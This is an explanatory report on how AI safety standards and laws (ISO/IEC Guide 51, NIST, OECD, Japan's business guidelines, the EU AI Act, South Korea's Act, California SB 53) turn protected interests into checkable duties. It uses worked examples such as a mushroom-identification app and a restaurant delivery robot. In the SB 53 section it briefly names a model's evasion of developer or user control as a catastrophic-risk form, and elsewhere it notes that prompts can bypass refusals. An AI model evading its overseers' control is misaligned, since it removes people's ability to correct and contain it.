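# Protected Interests in AI Safety Standards: Life, Physical Integrity, Mental Wellbeing and the Environment

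## Which interests are protected, and how a duty becomes an obligation

AI safety laws, guidelines and technical standards set out what AI systems must not damage and what the organisations behind them must do about it. Most start from a short list of things worth protecting, called protected interests: human life, the body, the mind, property and the environment. Engineers have used such lists for machinery and household appliances for decades, and AI rules borrow a good deal from them. Human-rights law has also influenced these rules.

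A list of protected interests does not assign anyone a task. "Do not harm the body" applies equally to the developer that trains a model, the provider that offers a product under its own name and the deployer that uses the product in its work, but an inspector would have nothing to measure at any of them. The same is true of "use properly", another broad duty in AI guidelines. Before anyone can check compliance, somebody has to turn the phrase into a limit, a test or a document, and the method for doing that is older than AI.

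### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the method comes from Guide 51, a short text that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for the committees that write technical standards. ISO and IEC confirmed the current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), in July 2025.

In Guide 51, harm means that people are injured or their health suffers, or that property or the environment is damaged. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are, whether something goes wrong, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. A model that can give a wrong drug dose is a hazard as soon as it is trained. The risk it poses depends on who asks it about doses, how often it errs, and whether a pharmacist checks the answer before it reaches the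 patient.

Under these definitions, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Some risk always remains. ISO/IEC discourage using "safe" as an adjective because readers take it as a guarantee that there is no risk, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

An acceptance criterion separates tolerable from intolerable risk, and the general texts do not supply one. ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019), the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to write its criteria into a plan and judge each risk against them, but leaves the level open. ISO thought a universal level would be meaningless across so many kinds of device, and that local laws, customs and values were a better guide. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a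 voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also leaves the level open for AI. It tells organisations to follow any criteria their sector already has, and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST concedes that a risk-management framework may not yet be readily applicable where risk tolerance remains unresolved.

### Whether "harm" includes mental harm

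The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 (1990) defined harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. The second edition, *Safety aspects* (1999), added damage to the environment, and the 2014 edition dropped the word "physical".

ISO/IEC gave no reason for the change in 2014, and it is not in the foreword's list of main changes. Five years later, the medical-device working group explained in an annex to ISO 14971 that "physical" was redundant because injury already includes physical damage. The group also wrote that it intended damage to health to include unreasonable psychological stress, such as the stress that can follow a false positive diagnosis.

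Protection of the mind probably did not begin in 2014. In the 1999 definition, "physical" modified only "injury", not "damage to the health of people", and a depressive illness is damage to health on any ordinary reading. A note on the website of the German consultancy Johner Institut similarly argues that the latest ISO 14971 did not make mental impairment a new kind of harm, since it removed "physical" from the definition without adding "mental".

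Because the 2014 wording deleted "physical", a manufacturer can no longer claim that distress short of illness is not an injury because it is not physical. It has to argue that such distress is not an injury at all. But the definition still does not mention the mind or set a threshold for mental injury. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, still uses the 1999 wording. A second Electropedia entry covers physical injury or damage to persons, property and livestock, but omits the environment. A committee that takes its definitions from Electropedia will write a narrower standard than one that uses the current guide.

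### Seven lists compared

Six AI texts can be compared with Guide 51: the NIST framework, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, California's SB 53, and the definition of an "AI incident" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD repeats that definition in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

| Text | Force | Interests named | Left out |
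|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Guide 51 | Guidance for standards committees | Health of people, property, environment | Rights, livelihood, democratic life; the mind, unless it counts as health |
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary | Rights and liberties, physical and psychological safety, economic opportunity, groups, society, organisations, environment | Any level at which harm becomes unacceptable |
| OECD, AI incident | Definition for reporting | Health, critical infrastructure, human and labour rights, intellectual property, other property, communities, environment | The mind by name; any minimum severity |
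| Japan's guidelines, safety principle | Voluntary | Life, body, mind, property, environment | Privacy and fairness, which have their own principles; any threshold |
| EU AI Act, statement of purpose | Binding | Health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, rule of law, environment | Property, though later definitions, such as those of a safety component and a serious incident, include it |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Binding | Life, physical safety, basic rights | The mind by name, property, environment |
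| California, SB 53, catastrophic risk | Binding | Life and body (more than 50 people), property (more than $1 billion) | The mind, rights, environment and smaller losses |

The same words have different purposes or meanings in different rows. Japan's guidelines list interests that businesses should not harm, while the OECD uses its list to determine which events to count. For the OECD, an "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, whereas in Guide 51 a hazard is a potential source of harm, which can exist for years without any event occurring.

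South Korea's Act, in force since January 2026, attaches extra duties to "high-impact" systems. A system is high-impact if it may significantly affect or endanger any of the Act's three interests (human life, physical safety and basic rights) and is used in a listed field. The fields are energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, decisions about public services, and the assessment of school pupils. A presidential decree can add more. A system that endangers life in a field outside the list does not carry the extra duties.

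SB 53 took effect the same month and covers developers of frontier models, which the law takes to be models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

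- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of control by the developer or user.

A hundred deaths in a hundred separate incidents would not meet the threshold. However, the law's reporting duty covers even a single death or bodily injury if it results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights.

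Texts that name more protected interests tend to have less legal force. The voluntary NIST and Japanese texts name almost every interest, while California's binding rules for developers cover very few. The EU AI Act is the exception because it is both broad and binding, but someone must work out what protecting "fundamental rights" requires of a particular product. Mental wellbeing is the least protected interest in the binding texts. As the OECD summarises the EU Act, harm may be material or immaterial and includes psychological harm, but that wording comes from a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own.

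*Risks and harms*, a page of the Australian Department of Industry's voluntary AI standard, lists nearly the same human categories as NIST, including psychological safety, but has no entry for the environment. None of these lists is permanent. According to NIST, the White House told the institute in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence.

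### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Whether a hazard harms anyone depends on how people use the product, so a rule has to specify which uses it covers. Guide 51 starts with intended use, meaning use in line with the information that comes with the product. That was the whole definition in 1999. The 2014 edition added that "generally understood patterns of usage" determine the intended use when a product comes without such information, so a provider gains nothing by not stating what its product is for.

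Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO/IEC include the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities in this definition. They remark that, to many suppliers, the end user never seems to use the product as intended. Designers should still allow for predictable behaviour.

Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* divides misuse of medical devices into use errors, such as pressing the wrong button, and "abnormal use", which is deliberate. Some abnormal use is easy to foresee, such as a doctor using a device for a condition the manufacturer never listed. Sabotage usually falls outside the analysis, but van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind the standard, makes an exception for hacking, which a manufacturer can reasonably foresee.

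The EU AI Act defines similar versions of both concepts. It bases the intended purpose on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so an advertisement can widen it. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

This analysis works best for products with a single purpose. Australia's Department of Industry points out that people can more easily use general-purpose systems in ways their designers never considered. If a chatbot's intended purpose is to answer questions, almost nothing a user types is misuse in the engineering sense, so most of the analysis must be based on what users can be expected to ask.

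### The steps, with an example

Guide 51 has a five-step procedure: identify the users, identify the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. To turn a statutory duty into something an inspector can check, one must also specify, before these steps, which interest is protected and what counts as harming it, and, after them, who must act and what proves that they did.

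According to ISO/IEC, the critical issue for drafters is who carries out the risk assessment. A standards committee can assess known hazards once and publish the result as a product requirement, or it can prescribe a process by which each manufacturer finds and assesses its own hazards. Inspectors can check a product requirement by measuring a value, but they check a process mostly by reading files.

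A hypothetical company sells an app for nature study that names wild mushrooms from photographs. People submit a million photographs a year. All the figures below are made up.

1. Name the interest: the life and health of users and of anyone they cook for.
2. Define the harm: a poisoning that puts someone in hospital or kills them.
3. List the hazards. The main one is a wrong name that passes off a deadly mushroom as an edible one. In nature study the error spoils a notebook. The foreseeable misuse is that people will eat what they have identified.
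4. Estimate the risk. Suppose 2% of photographs come from people deciding whether to eat the mushroom, and in one of every 1,000 such cases the app gives a deadly species an edible name. That makes 20 hazardous situations a year. If people eat the mushroom in half of them, ten poisonings follow.
5. Set an acceptance criterion. The company settles on one poisoning per ten million photographs, or one in ten years at present volumes. It needs a hundredfold reduction.
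6. Choose measures. The app stops naming species in any family that contains a deadly one and gives only the family, which removes 95% of the dangerous errors. It also withholds the name when a user mentions food, which stops 90% of the cases that remain. The expected rate falls from ten poisonings a year to 0.05, or one in twenty years. The company adds a warning as well and gives it no credit in the sum.
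7. Assign the measures. The developer of the image model builds in the family-level limit. The provider builds the food block, writes the warning and collects reports of poisonings. A nature reserve that lends visitors tablets with the app on them, a deployer, keeps the software current and does not offer it on foraging walks.
8. Require evidence. The first measure should bring dangerous misnamings down to one in 20,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 60,000 test photographs of the kind foragers take, without a single such error. The provider needs separate tests for the food block.

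The fourth step uses a decomposition that van Vroonhoven describes, P = P₁ × P₂. P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, here 20 in a million, and P₂ is the probability that it leads to harm, here one half. The split is optional but practical, because different measures act on different factors. It also shows which assumptions are weak. The company knows its model's error rate far better than it knows how many of its users are hungry, and multiplying the two reductions in step 6 assumes that the food block works as well on the remaining errors as on the others.

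These steps turn "do not harm life" into a test that an outsider can repeat on 60,000 photographs. ISO/IEC recommend that safety requirements in general take this form, with a performance characteristic (such as the stopping distance of a machine travelling at 20 km/h), a value and a method of verification. The fifth step is the weakest because the company chose its own criterion. Under a process standard like ISO 14971, inspectors check compliance in the manufacturer's risk management file, so a lax criterion faithfully applied could pass unless a regulator or a product standard sets a stricter one.

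The seventh step is particularly difficult for AI. As NIST notes, a developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and a deployer may not recognise that its own use creates risks the developer never considered. The OECD bases a business's responsibility on its part in the harm. A business that caused or contributed to an adverse impact should help to remedy it, while one directly linked to the harm only through a business relationship should use its influence on the other parties.

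### Why design comes before instructions

ISO/IEC ranked the measures in step 6 in order of preference, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. This order was a recommendation ("should") in 1999 and became a requirement ("shall") in 2014, accompanied by the statement that information for use "shall not be a substitute" for the correct application of the other measures.

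Protection built into a product's characteristics is preferred because it tends to keep working, while guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions. Van Vroonhoven illustrates the most and least reliable measures with the reuse of a single-use medical device. A manufacturer can design the device so that nobody can use it twice, or print a warning against reuse.

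A proper-use rule, which keeps a system within its intended purpose and conditions, can be addressed to users or to the provider. A rule for users is information, the least reliable kind of measure. If the mushroom company had relied on its warning alone, 99 of every 100 people about to eat a deadly mushroom would have had to obey it. An AI guideline that only tells people to use systems properly therefore relies on a last resort without first trying more reliable measures. When the rule is addressed to the provider, it becomes a constraint on the product that the provider can test before release.

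Some risks depend on working practices that designers can't control. ISO/IEC still want instructions for those risks, but warn that unnecessary information makes the necessary information less effective. Van Vroonhoven also separates information for safety, which covers what a user should do or avoid, from disclosure of residual risk, which describes the danger that remains. Only the first is a risk control measure. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes looks more like disclosure, so a provider probably shouldn't count it as a control.

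How the three levels apply to an AI model is open to argument. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its operating characteristics, which fits the Guide 51 definition of inherently safe design. But users can often bypass the refusal with prompts, and in that respect it resembles a guard. Durability is the reason for preferring design, so it seems fairer to classify a refusal by how well it withstands attack than by where engineers put it.

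### Ranking harms without a number

Often the probability of harm cannot be estimated, and ISO 14971 then has the manufacturer list the possible consequences and evaluate those. Risk scales can also use words instead of numbers. The risk chart that van Vroonhoven describes rates severity from minor to fatal and probability from improbable to frequent, with the caution that a chart alone is not an acceptance criterion. Such scales can also cover mental harm, since the Johner Institute's English-language blog includes psychological stress among the features that can define a severity class.

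Impact assessment also covers rights, communities and the environment. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) guides organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation following it sets its own impact scales and its own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. It then documents intended and unintended uses, the people affected, benefits and harms, system failures and foreseeable misuse, and the measures it will take. An annex provides a taxonomy of harms and benefits.

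The OECD asks businesses to address the most significant risks first, judged by severity and likelihood. The usual test of severity comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 and the OECD's general due diligence guidance of 2018. It has three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is how far it reaches, for instance how many people it affects. Irremediable character, the UN's term, is whether anyone can restore what the harm took away.

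The mushroom app illustrates the ranking. Wrong names in nature diaries have wide scope, but they are trivial and easy to correct. A death affects few people, but it is the gravest harm and cannot be reversed. Suppose the app also publishes where users found rare fungi, and collectors strip a site. No one knows how often this would happen. The scope is one patch of woodland and the scale is moderate, but the colony may never grow back. That ranks the harm well above the diary errors and gives the provider reason to blur the locations. Under UN guidance on the principles, a harm can be severe because of its scale, its scope or the difficulty of reversing it; it need not meet all three criteria. For human rights, the guidance also gives severity more weight than likelihood, so a low probability does not excuse neglect of a grave harm. Under the Guide 51 approach, by contrast, a low enough probability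 can make a severe harm tolerable.

Two careful assessors can rank the same harms differently, and neither text gives a formula for choosing between their rankings. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, requires an impact assessment. An auditor can establish that the organisation carried one out, that it covered foreseeable misuse, and that the highest-ranked harms led to some measure with a named owner, but not that the ranking is correct.

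## Japan's AI Guidelines for Business: one safety principle divided among three roles

Japan's main guidance on AI for companies is the non-binding *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry first issued it in April 2024, merging three older documents, and published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. It covers everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, including public bodies. It does not cover consumers or suppliers of data, although it sets out what businesses should do for consumers.

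Ten principles apply to all businesses, and safety is the second. It has three parts: consideration for human life, body, property, mind and the environment; proper use; and proper training, which concerns the data a model learns from. The ministries add items for each role, labeled with a letter for the role and a number for the principle. The safety items are D-2 for developers, P-2 for providers and U-2 for deployers, whom the ministries call AI business users. All three sets apply to a company that trains a model, sells it and uses it in its own offices.

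The safety principle protects "stakeholders". In the Japanese original, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), that word covers anyone the use of AI may affect, directly or indirectly, so a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot is also a stakeholder.

### "Should" for the body, "important" for the mind

The Japanese text states the principle in two sentences, the second weaker than the first. Businesses "should" (*subeki*) not harm the life, body or property of stakeholders. It is also "important" (*jūyō*) that they not harm the mind or the environment. The English version puts the mind in the stronger sentence, where businesses "should avoid damage to the lives, bodies, minds, and properties of stakeholders", and keeps only the environment in the weaker one.

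The ministries call the English version a provisional translation and refer readers to the original, so the Japanese wording prevails. The mismatch predates version 1.2, since a marked-up comparison from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications shows no change to the English sentences from version 1.1.

Neither verb creates a legal duty, but the ministries edit their verbs with some care, so the difference may be more than stylistic. In version 1.1 they wrote that developers of the most advanced systems "should comply" with the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan led in 2023. In version 1.2 they say only that it is desirable for those developers to refer to the code.

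"Should" also tends to appear where other law already applies. Businesses should not violate constitutional or internationally recognised human rights, and should obey existing statutes. Under the privacy principle, respecting privacy is "important", but businesses "should" obey privacy laws. Education, fair competition and innovation are only "expected". The ministries also use "should" for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, so the pattern isn't perfect. Still, it suggests that life, body and property get the stronger verb because Japanese law has long protected them, whereas mental harm short of illness and damage to the environment are harder to attribute to a single wrongdoer.

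If that is right, the difference is about priority, and a company that cannot afford every measure would prevent physical harm before mental harm. The maker of a companion chatbot who reads only the English would rank a user's distress with a broken arm, while one who reads the Japanese would rank it with the chatbot's electricity use. The ranking has little effect on the later items for developers and providers, which name all five interests together and attach the same measures to them. None of these items defines mental harm or sets a threshold for it.

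The human-centric principle protects the mind more firmly. Businesses are not to develop, provide or use AI to improperly manipulate people's decisions, cognition or emotions, or AI that relies on manipulation people can't consciously perceive. They are also to take measures against excessive dependence on AI. The same principle includes an item on considering a system's environmental effects over its whole life cycle, for instance by choosing lighter models.

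### Six measures and a missing criterion

Under the heading of consideration for the five interests, the ministries list what all three roles should do:

- **Reliability.** The system meets its requirements, including accurate output.
- **Robustness.** It keeps up its performance in varied conditions and does not make gross errors over irrelevant events.
- **Controllability.** People can control it, with regular and objective monitoring where necessary. How much control depends on how serious and how likely a violation of rights would be.
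- **Risk analysis.** The business analyses the risks and then avoids, reduces, transfers or accepts them.
- **Advance measures.** Where harm is possible, the business works out beforehand what to do, informs stakeholders, and specifies the rules of use and what others must do.
- **Incident response.** It prepares its response to a loss of safety so that it can act quickly.

These measures cover much of the Guide 51 procedure, but they include no criterion for when a business may "accept" a risk. They also do not rank the four options, so transferring a risk is treated as equal to avoiding it. Buying insurance, for example, transfers the cost of an injury to someone else but does not protect the person who might be injured.

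The governance chapter comes closest to a criterion. In it, the ministries ask businesses to manage risk at a level acceptable to stakeholders. Stakeholders include everyone affected, so the people exposed to a risk ought to have a say in whether it is acceptable. This is more demanding than letting a manufacturer choose its own level. The ministries encourage dialogue with stakeholders but give no procedure for finding out what level of risk they would accept.

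The ministries take a risk-based approach, in which effort should match the size and probability of the harm. They also want businesses to consider their own limited resources when deciding how much to do. This is reasonable for paperwork but harder to defend for measures that protect bystanders, since a company's small size doesn't make them any safer.

### One robot, three roles

The AI Guidelines for Business list loss of control of a connected robot as an example of a risk in the items for both developers and providers. Suppose that one company trains a navigation model, a second builds it into a wheeled robot that carries food to tables, and a restaurant chain uses the robot. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

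| Item | What the Japanese text asks | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| D-2 i, data | Collect training data properly, handle personal data and protected works lawfully, control access | The developer films dining rooms lawfully and limits who can see the footage |
| D-2 ii, design | Consider performance that holds up even in unexpected environments, and ways to minimise risk, such as guardrails | It tests on wet floors and with crawling toddlers, and caps speed outside the learned model |
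| D-2 iii, proper use | Set clear guidance on safe use; choose a suitable base model for any further training | It specifies level indoor floors and no open pans of hot oil |
| P-2 i, risk measures | Keep up performance in varied conditions and consider ways to minimise risk | The provider adds an emergency stop and a safe halt when a sensor fails |
| P-2 ii, proper use | Write correct precautions, stay within the developer's intended range, compare intended and actual environments, check periodically how people use the system | It surveys each restaurant and finds one with a ramp to the terrace |
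| U-2 i, proper use | Follow the precautions, confirm that the system works to specification, enter accurate and current data, understand the output's limits | The chain updates the floor map whenever it moves the tables |

The ramp example shows where dividing the work helps most. The developer never sees the restaurant, and the chain may not know that the model learned only on level floors, but the provider can compare the restaurant with the training conditions. Separate items on transparency give it the information to do so. Developers are to tell others about the intended range of use, foreseeable risks, faults and updates, and providers are to pass on similar information in plain language. For example, the provider should tell the chain if an update lengthens the robot's braking distance.

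The roles can change with the contract. A footnote in the December 2024 edition of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2024) makes the deployer responsible for operation if the deployer acquires the system as its own asset, and the provider responsible if the deployer buys only a service. If the chain buys the robots, it operates them, but if it pays a monthly fee for food delivery to tables, the provider operates them. The roles can also change with the work, so a provider or deployer that fine-tunes or retrains the model should try to ensure safety as a developer would.

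The English translation differs from the Japanese here too. In English, the provider is to "take measures that prevent AI from causing any harm", whereas in Japanese it is to consider methods of minimising risk. In D-2 ii, the English omits the sentence about harm to the five interests and replaces it with one about guidance on safe use, which belongs to the next item. Only the English definition of "physical AI", a term for systems that sense and act on the physical world, requires action without human intervention, so a food robot that waits for a waiter to press "go" fits the Japanese definition more easily.

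The appendices for each role give companies further points, specific methods and references for each item, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026). The references include a guideline on machine-learning quality from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and the playbook that accompanies NIST's risk framework. A table lists risks, including hallucination, accidents involving loss of life, excessive dependence and energy consumption, with matching principles and countermeasures. Another appendix follows a hypothetical case through all three roles.

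The guidelines also include a checklist that summarises the main text and a worksheet for planning how a company will carry out each item. Before using the worksheet, the company decides who will be responsible for the work and enters a review date, both of which an outsider can verify. However, companies may adapt the worksheet and use only the items they need, and the 2024 appendix describes its methods as examples that nobody has to implement in full.

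An inspector visiting the restaurant could therefore ask for the floor map, the record of the site survey and the name on the worksheet. The inspector would need the contact limits in robot standards, not the guidelines, to decide whether the robot was travelling too fast or could hit a child too hard.

### How far the proper-use clause reaches

The general clause on proper use applies to all three roles, but its phrase about control limits different things in the Japanese and English versions. In a close translation of the Japanese, businesses should develop, provide and use AI in a way that avoids harm, as far as they can control it, from provision or use outside the original purpose. In the English version, they should develop, provide or use AI "within the range in which the AI business actor can control" and prevent damage from provision or use outside that purpose.

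In Japanese, the phrase means that a business must prevent harm only as far as it has control. In English, the phrase limits which systems a business may develop, provide or use at all, and the duty to prevent damage has no stated limit. The difference matters when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Taken literally, the English version counts against publication because the developer can't control what strangers do with the weights, whereas under the Japanese version most of the developer's duty would end on release.

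The Japanese reading fits the rest of the text better. Under another item, developers should consider the social effects of making a system open source, which assumes that they are allowed to. But when a duty covers only what a business controls, the business can reduce that duty by giving up control or by not monitoring how the system is used. If waiters let children ride on the food robot, a provider that monitors the load on each trip would notice and could intervene, but one that collects no data could claim it didn't know.

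Two features of the text narrow this gap. First, the clause covers development as well as provision and use, so it is natural to judge control at the time of each decision. Before release, a developer still controls the training, the safeguards, the licence and whether to release at all. Second, under P-2 ii, providers should verify periodically that people are using the system for proper purposes, so a provider that never checks has failed to follow a separate item. In the robot example, the restaurant can forbid the rides, and the provider could fit a load sensor that stops the wheels when someone climbs on. On this reading, the clause calls for the sensor because fitting it is within the provider's control.

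The clause has no foreseeability test. It covers any departure from the original purpose, and D-2 iii expressly addresses uses the developer had not envisaged, whereas the EU AI Act and Guide 51 cover only reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Japanese duty therefore extends to more kinds of misuse but is limited to what the actor can control. The measures in D-2 iii are mostly guidance, which Guide 51 treats as the least reliable kind of measure. D-2 ii provides stronger protection because it requires developers to consider performance in unexpected environments.

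The rest of the proper-use part concerns generative AI, which can now produce very convincing images, sound and text. Businesses should therefore guard against misunderstanding, prejudice and infringement of intellectual property, for example by having a person review the output or by adding a watermark. Under the third part of the safety principle, on training, businesses should use accurate and, where necessary, up-to-date data, and take care to exclude illegal material such as pirated copies.

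### A second guideline with a shorter list

Japan has another non-binding guideline on the same subject, provided for by the AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted this *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) on 19 December 2025. It is addressed to research institutes, businesses, national and local government, and citizens, so it covers the diners who fall outside the ministries' guidelines.

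The safety element of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business is that AI should not harm "human life, body, or property, etc." It does not mention the mind, but a footnote to "etc." adds freedom and honour, which deepfakes such as fake videos, sexually altered images and imitated voices can harm through threats or defamation. Environmental impact comes under innovation, where businesses are to promote new technology while ensuring sustainability.

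Life, body, freedom, honour and property are also the five interests in Article 222 of Japan's Penal Code, which punishes threats to harm them. The footnote is about threats, so the drafters may well have been thinking of Article 222. If so, that would help explain why their list doesn't mention the mind. Much of the distress from a sexual deepfake could still count as harm to honour, but only the word "etc." could cover distress from months of conversation with a chatbot that insults nobody.

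| | Ministries' guidelines, version 1.2 | Government guideline, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Life, body, property | "Should" not harm | Named under safety |
| Mind | "Important" not to harm | Not named |
| Freedom and honour | Not named in the safety principle | Named in a footnote on deepfakes |
| Environment | "Important" not to harm | Named under innovation |
| Roles | Developer, provider, deployer | Research institutes, businesses, governments, citizens |

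The Strategic Headquarters wanted other domestic guidelines revised where appropriate to match the intent of its own. Three months later, the ministries published version 1.2 of their text with its two safety sentences unchanged. A company can satisfy both documents by following the longer list and adding freedom and honour.

The December guideline's safety advice for businesses is brief. They should assess the risk of crimes such as fraud and cyberattacks, suppress hallucinations and other improper output, prevent malfunctions, and develop ways to identify AI-generated content. When they supply AI to others, they should explain its limits and prohibited uses. The Headquarters deliberately gives no single definition or standard of appropriateness, on the grounds that the risks and society's tolerance of them may both change.

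### Who pays when a robot injures someone

A voluntary principle may gain legal weight after an accident. In the December guideline, the government undertook to set out the issues around who is responsible when AI causes problems, and to clarify as far as it can how existing law should be interpreted. The economy ministry has worked on civil liability through example cases, including one in which a mobile robot injures a worker.

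The general law already gives such a worker several possible claims. Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's rights must pay compensation. The Product Liability Act makes a manufacturer liable for injury from a defective product without proof of negligence, but it covers only movable goods. These include a robot but not a navigation model supplied by download, although a fault in the model may make the robot that contains it defective. The employer also owes its workers a duty of safety under the Labour Contracts Act.

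In the restaurant example, an injured waiter could therefore sue the robot's manufacturer over a defect and the chain as employer. A claim against the model's developer would have to show negligence. In deciding what a careful developer would have done, a court could rely partly on D-2, although it is not binding. A developer's failure to test on wet floors would look worse if official guidance had recommended that systems perform in unexpected environments.

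The ministries seem to have had litigation in mind. When deciding how to keep logs and for how long, businesses should consider how important the records would be for finding the cause of an accident and proving the elements of liability. They should also settle by contract who is responsible for what. The division into roles is probably most useful here, because each item names a party and a task, and after an accident someone can check whether that party carried out the task.

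### Whether anyone can check a text without thresholds

The obvious objection is that a voluntary text without thresholds can't be checked. The food robot's provider could complete every line of the worksheet, record that it had "considered" guardrails, and still sell a robot that runs into people. The AI Promotion Act, the statute behind the guidelines, adds little pressure. According to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), an August newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group, the Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies.

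The ministries say they set goals and leave the methods to businesses because legislation lags behind the speed and complexity of AI development, and because rules with detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. The sanction they point to is the business a company may lose if society judges its efforts inadequate.

The argument about delay explains why Japan did not put detailed rules in a statute, but it explains less well why the guidelines contain no numbers. The ministries revise the guidelines as a "living document", and versions 1.1 and 1.2 appeared a year apart, so a wrong threshold could be corrected in about a year. A better defence, like ISO's for medical devices, is that the same principle has to cover recruitment software, cancer diagnosis and power-line inspection, and no single figure would suit them all. But sector rules would then have to supply the missing figures, and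 for many uses of general-purpose AI no sector rules do so.

Testing could fill some of the gap. The government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024, and the ministries refer businesses to the institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (version 1.10, March 2025). The guide sets out perspectives for evaluating systems built on large language models, including how they handle high-risk and unintended use. The institute has also released an evaluation tool. The guide doesn't set pass marks, so a company still has to choose the score at which its product is safe enough.

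One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies that they still need to act even without binding rules, because the two guidelines fill the gap the Act leaves. The arrangement may also change, since the government's second Basic Plan on AI, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, calls for active and continual review of the system, including the Act.

### Evidence of uptake

There is little public evidence that companies follow the safety principle. The best figures concern a related scheme, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, under which organisations describe how they follow the code of conduct for advanced AI. By March 2026, 25 organisations, including nine Japanese companies, had submitted reports, up from 24 in December 2025. By their own accounts, participants gained better coordination between teams and clearer internal communication. However, their reports concern the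 code of conduct and don't show that anyone has applied D-2 or P-2 to a product.

The appendices also describe governance at ten companies, including NEC, Toshiba, Panasonic, Fujitsu and SoftBank, and at the city of Kobe. These programmes are real, but the ministries chose them as illustrations, and the accounts follow earlier governance guidelines that the current text replaced. They suggest that large technology companies can work this way, but provide little evidence about a business like a restaurant chain.

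The ministries have surveyed businesses on how far they use the guidelines and drew on the answers for version 1.2. The slides on the update, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), record expert members' advice to give more examples of specific risks and countermeasures, and to keep local governments and small businesses in mind as the text grows longer. Some members also questioned whether the division into roles still reflects how AI affects society. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reported in June that a handbook and a chatbot to help companies use the guidelines were under consideration.

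## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Its rules on "high-risk" systems aim to protect health, safety and fundamental rights by giving specific tasks to the provider and the deployer of each system. Most of these rules will not apply until December 2027. A company that breaks the main ones risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, whereas one that ignores Japan's guidelines risks its reputation and perhaps a weaker position in court.

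Suppose a company sells a tool to control rooms that answer 112, the European emergency number. When every line is busy, an automated voice asks waiting callers what has happened. The tool scores each answer for urgency and moves the most urgent callers to the front of the queue. The company is the provider and a regional public control room is the deployer. All figures about them are invented.

### Classification by purpose

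An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics and the courts. Point 5(d) of the annex lists systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, or that set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances.

The provider still has to decide whether its product fits the description. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that assigns urgency to 112 calls and an assistant that listens alongside a call-taker for signs of a life-threatening emergency are both high-risk. Software that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call. The difference is small,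 since a transcript that shows "not breathing" in red type comes close to an alert.

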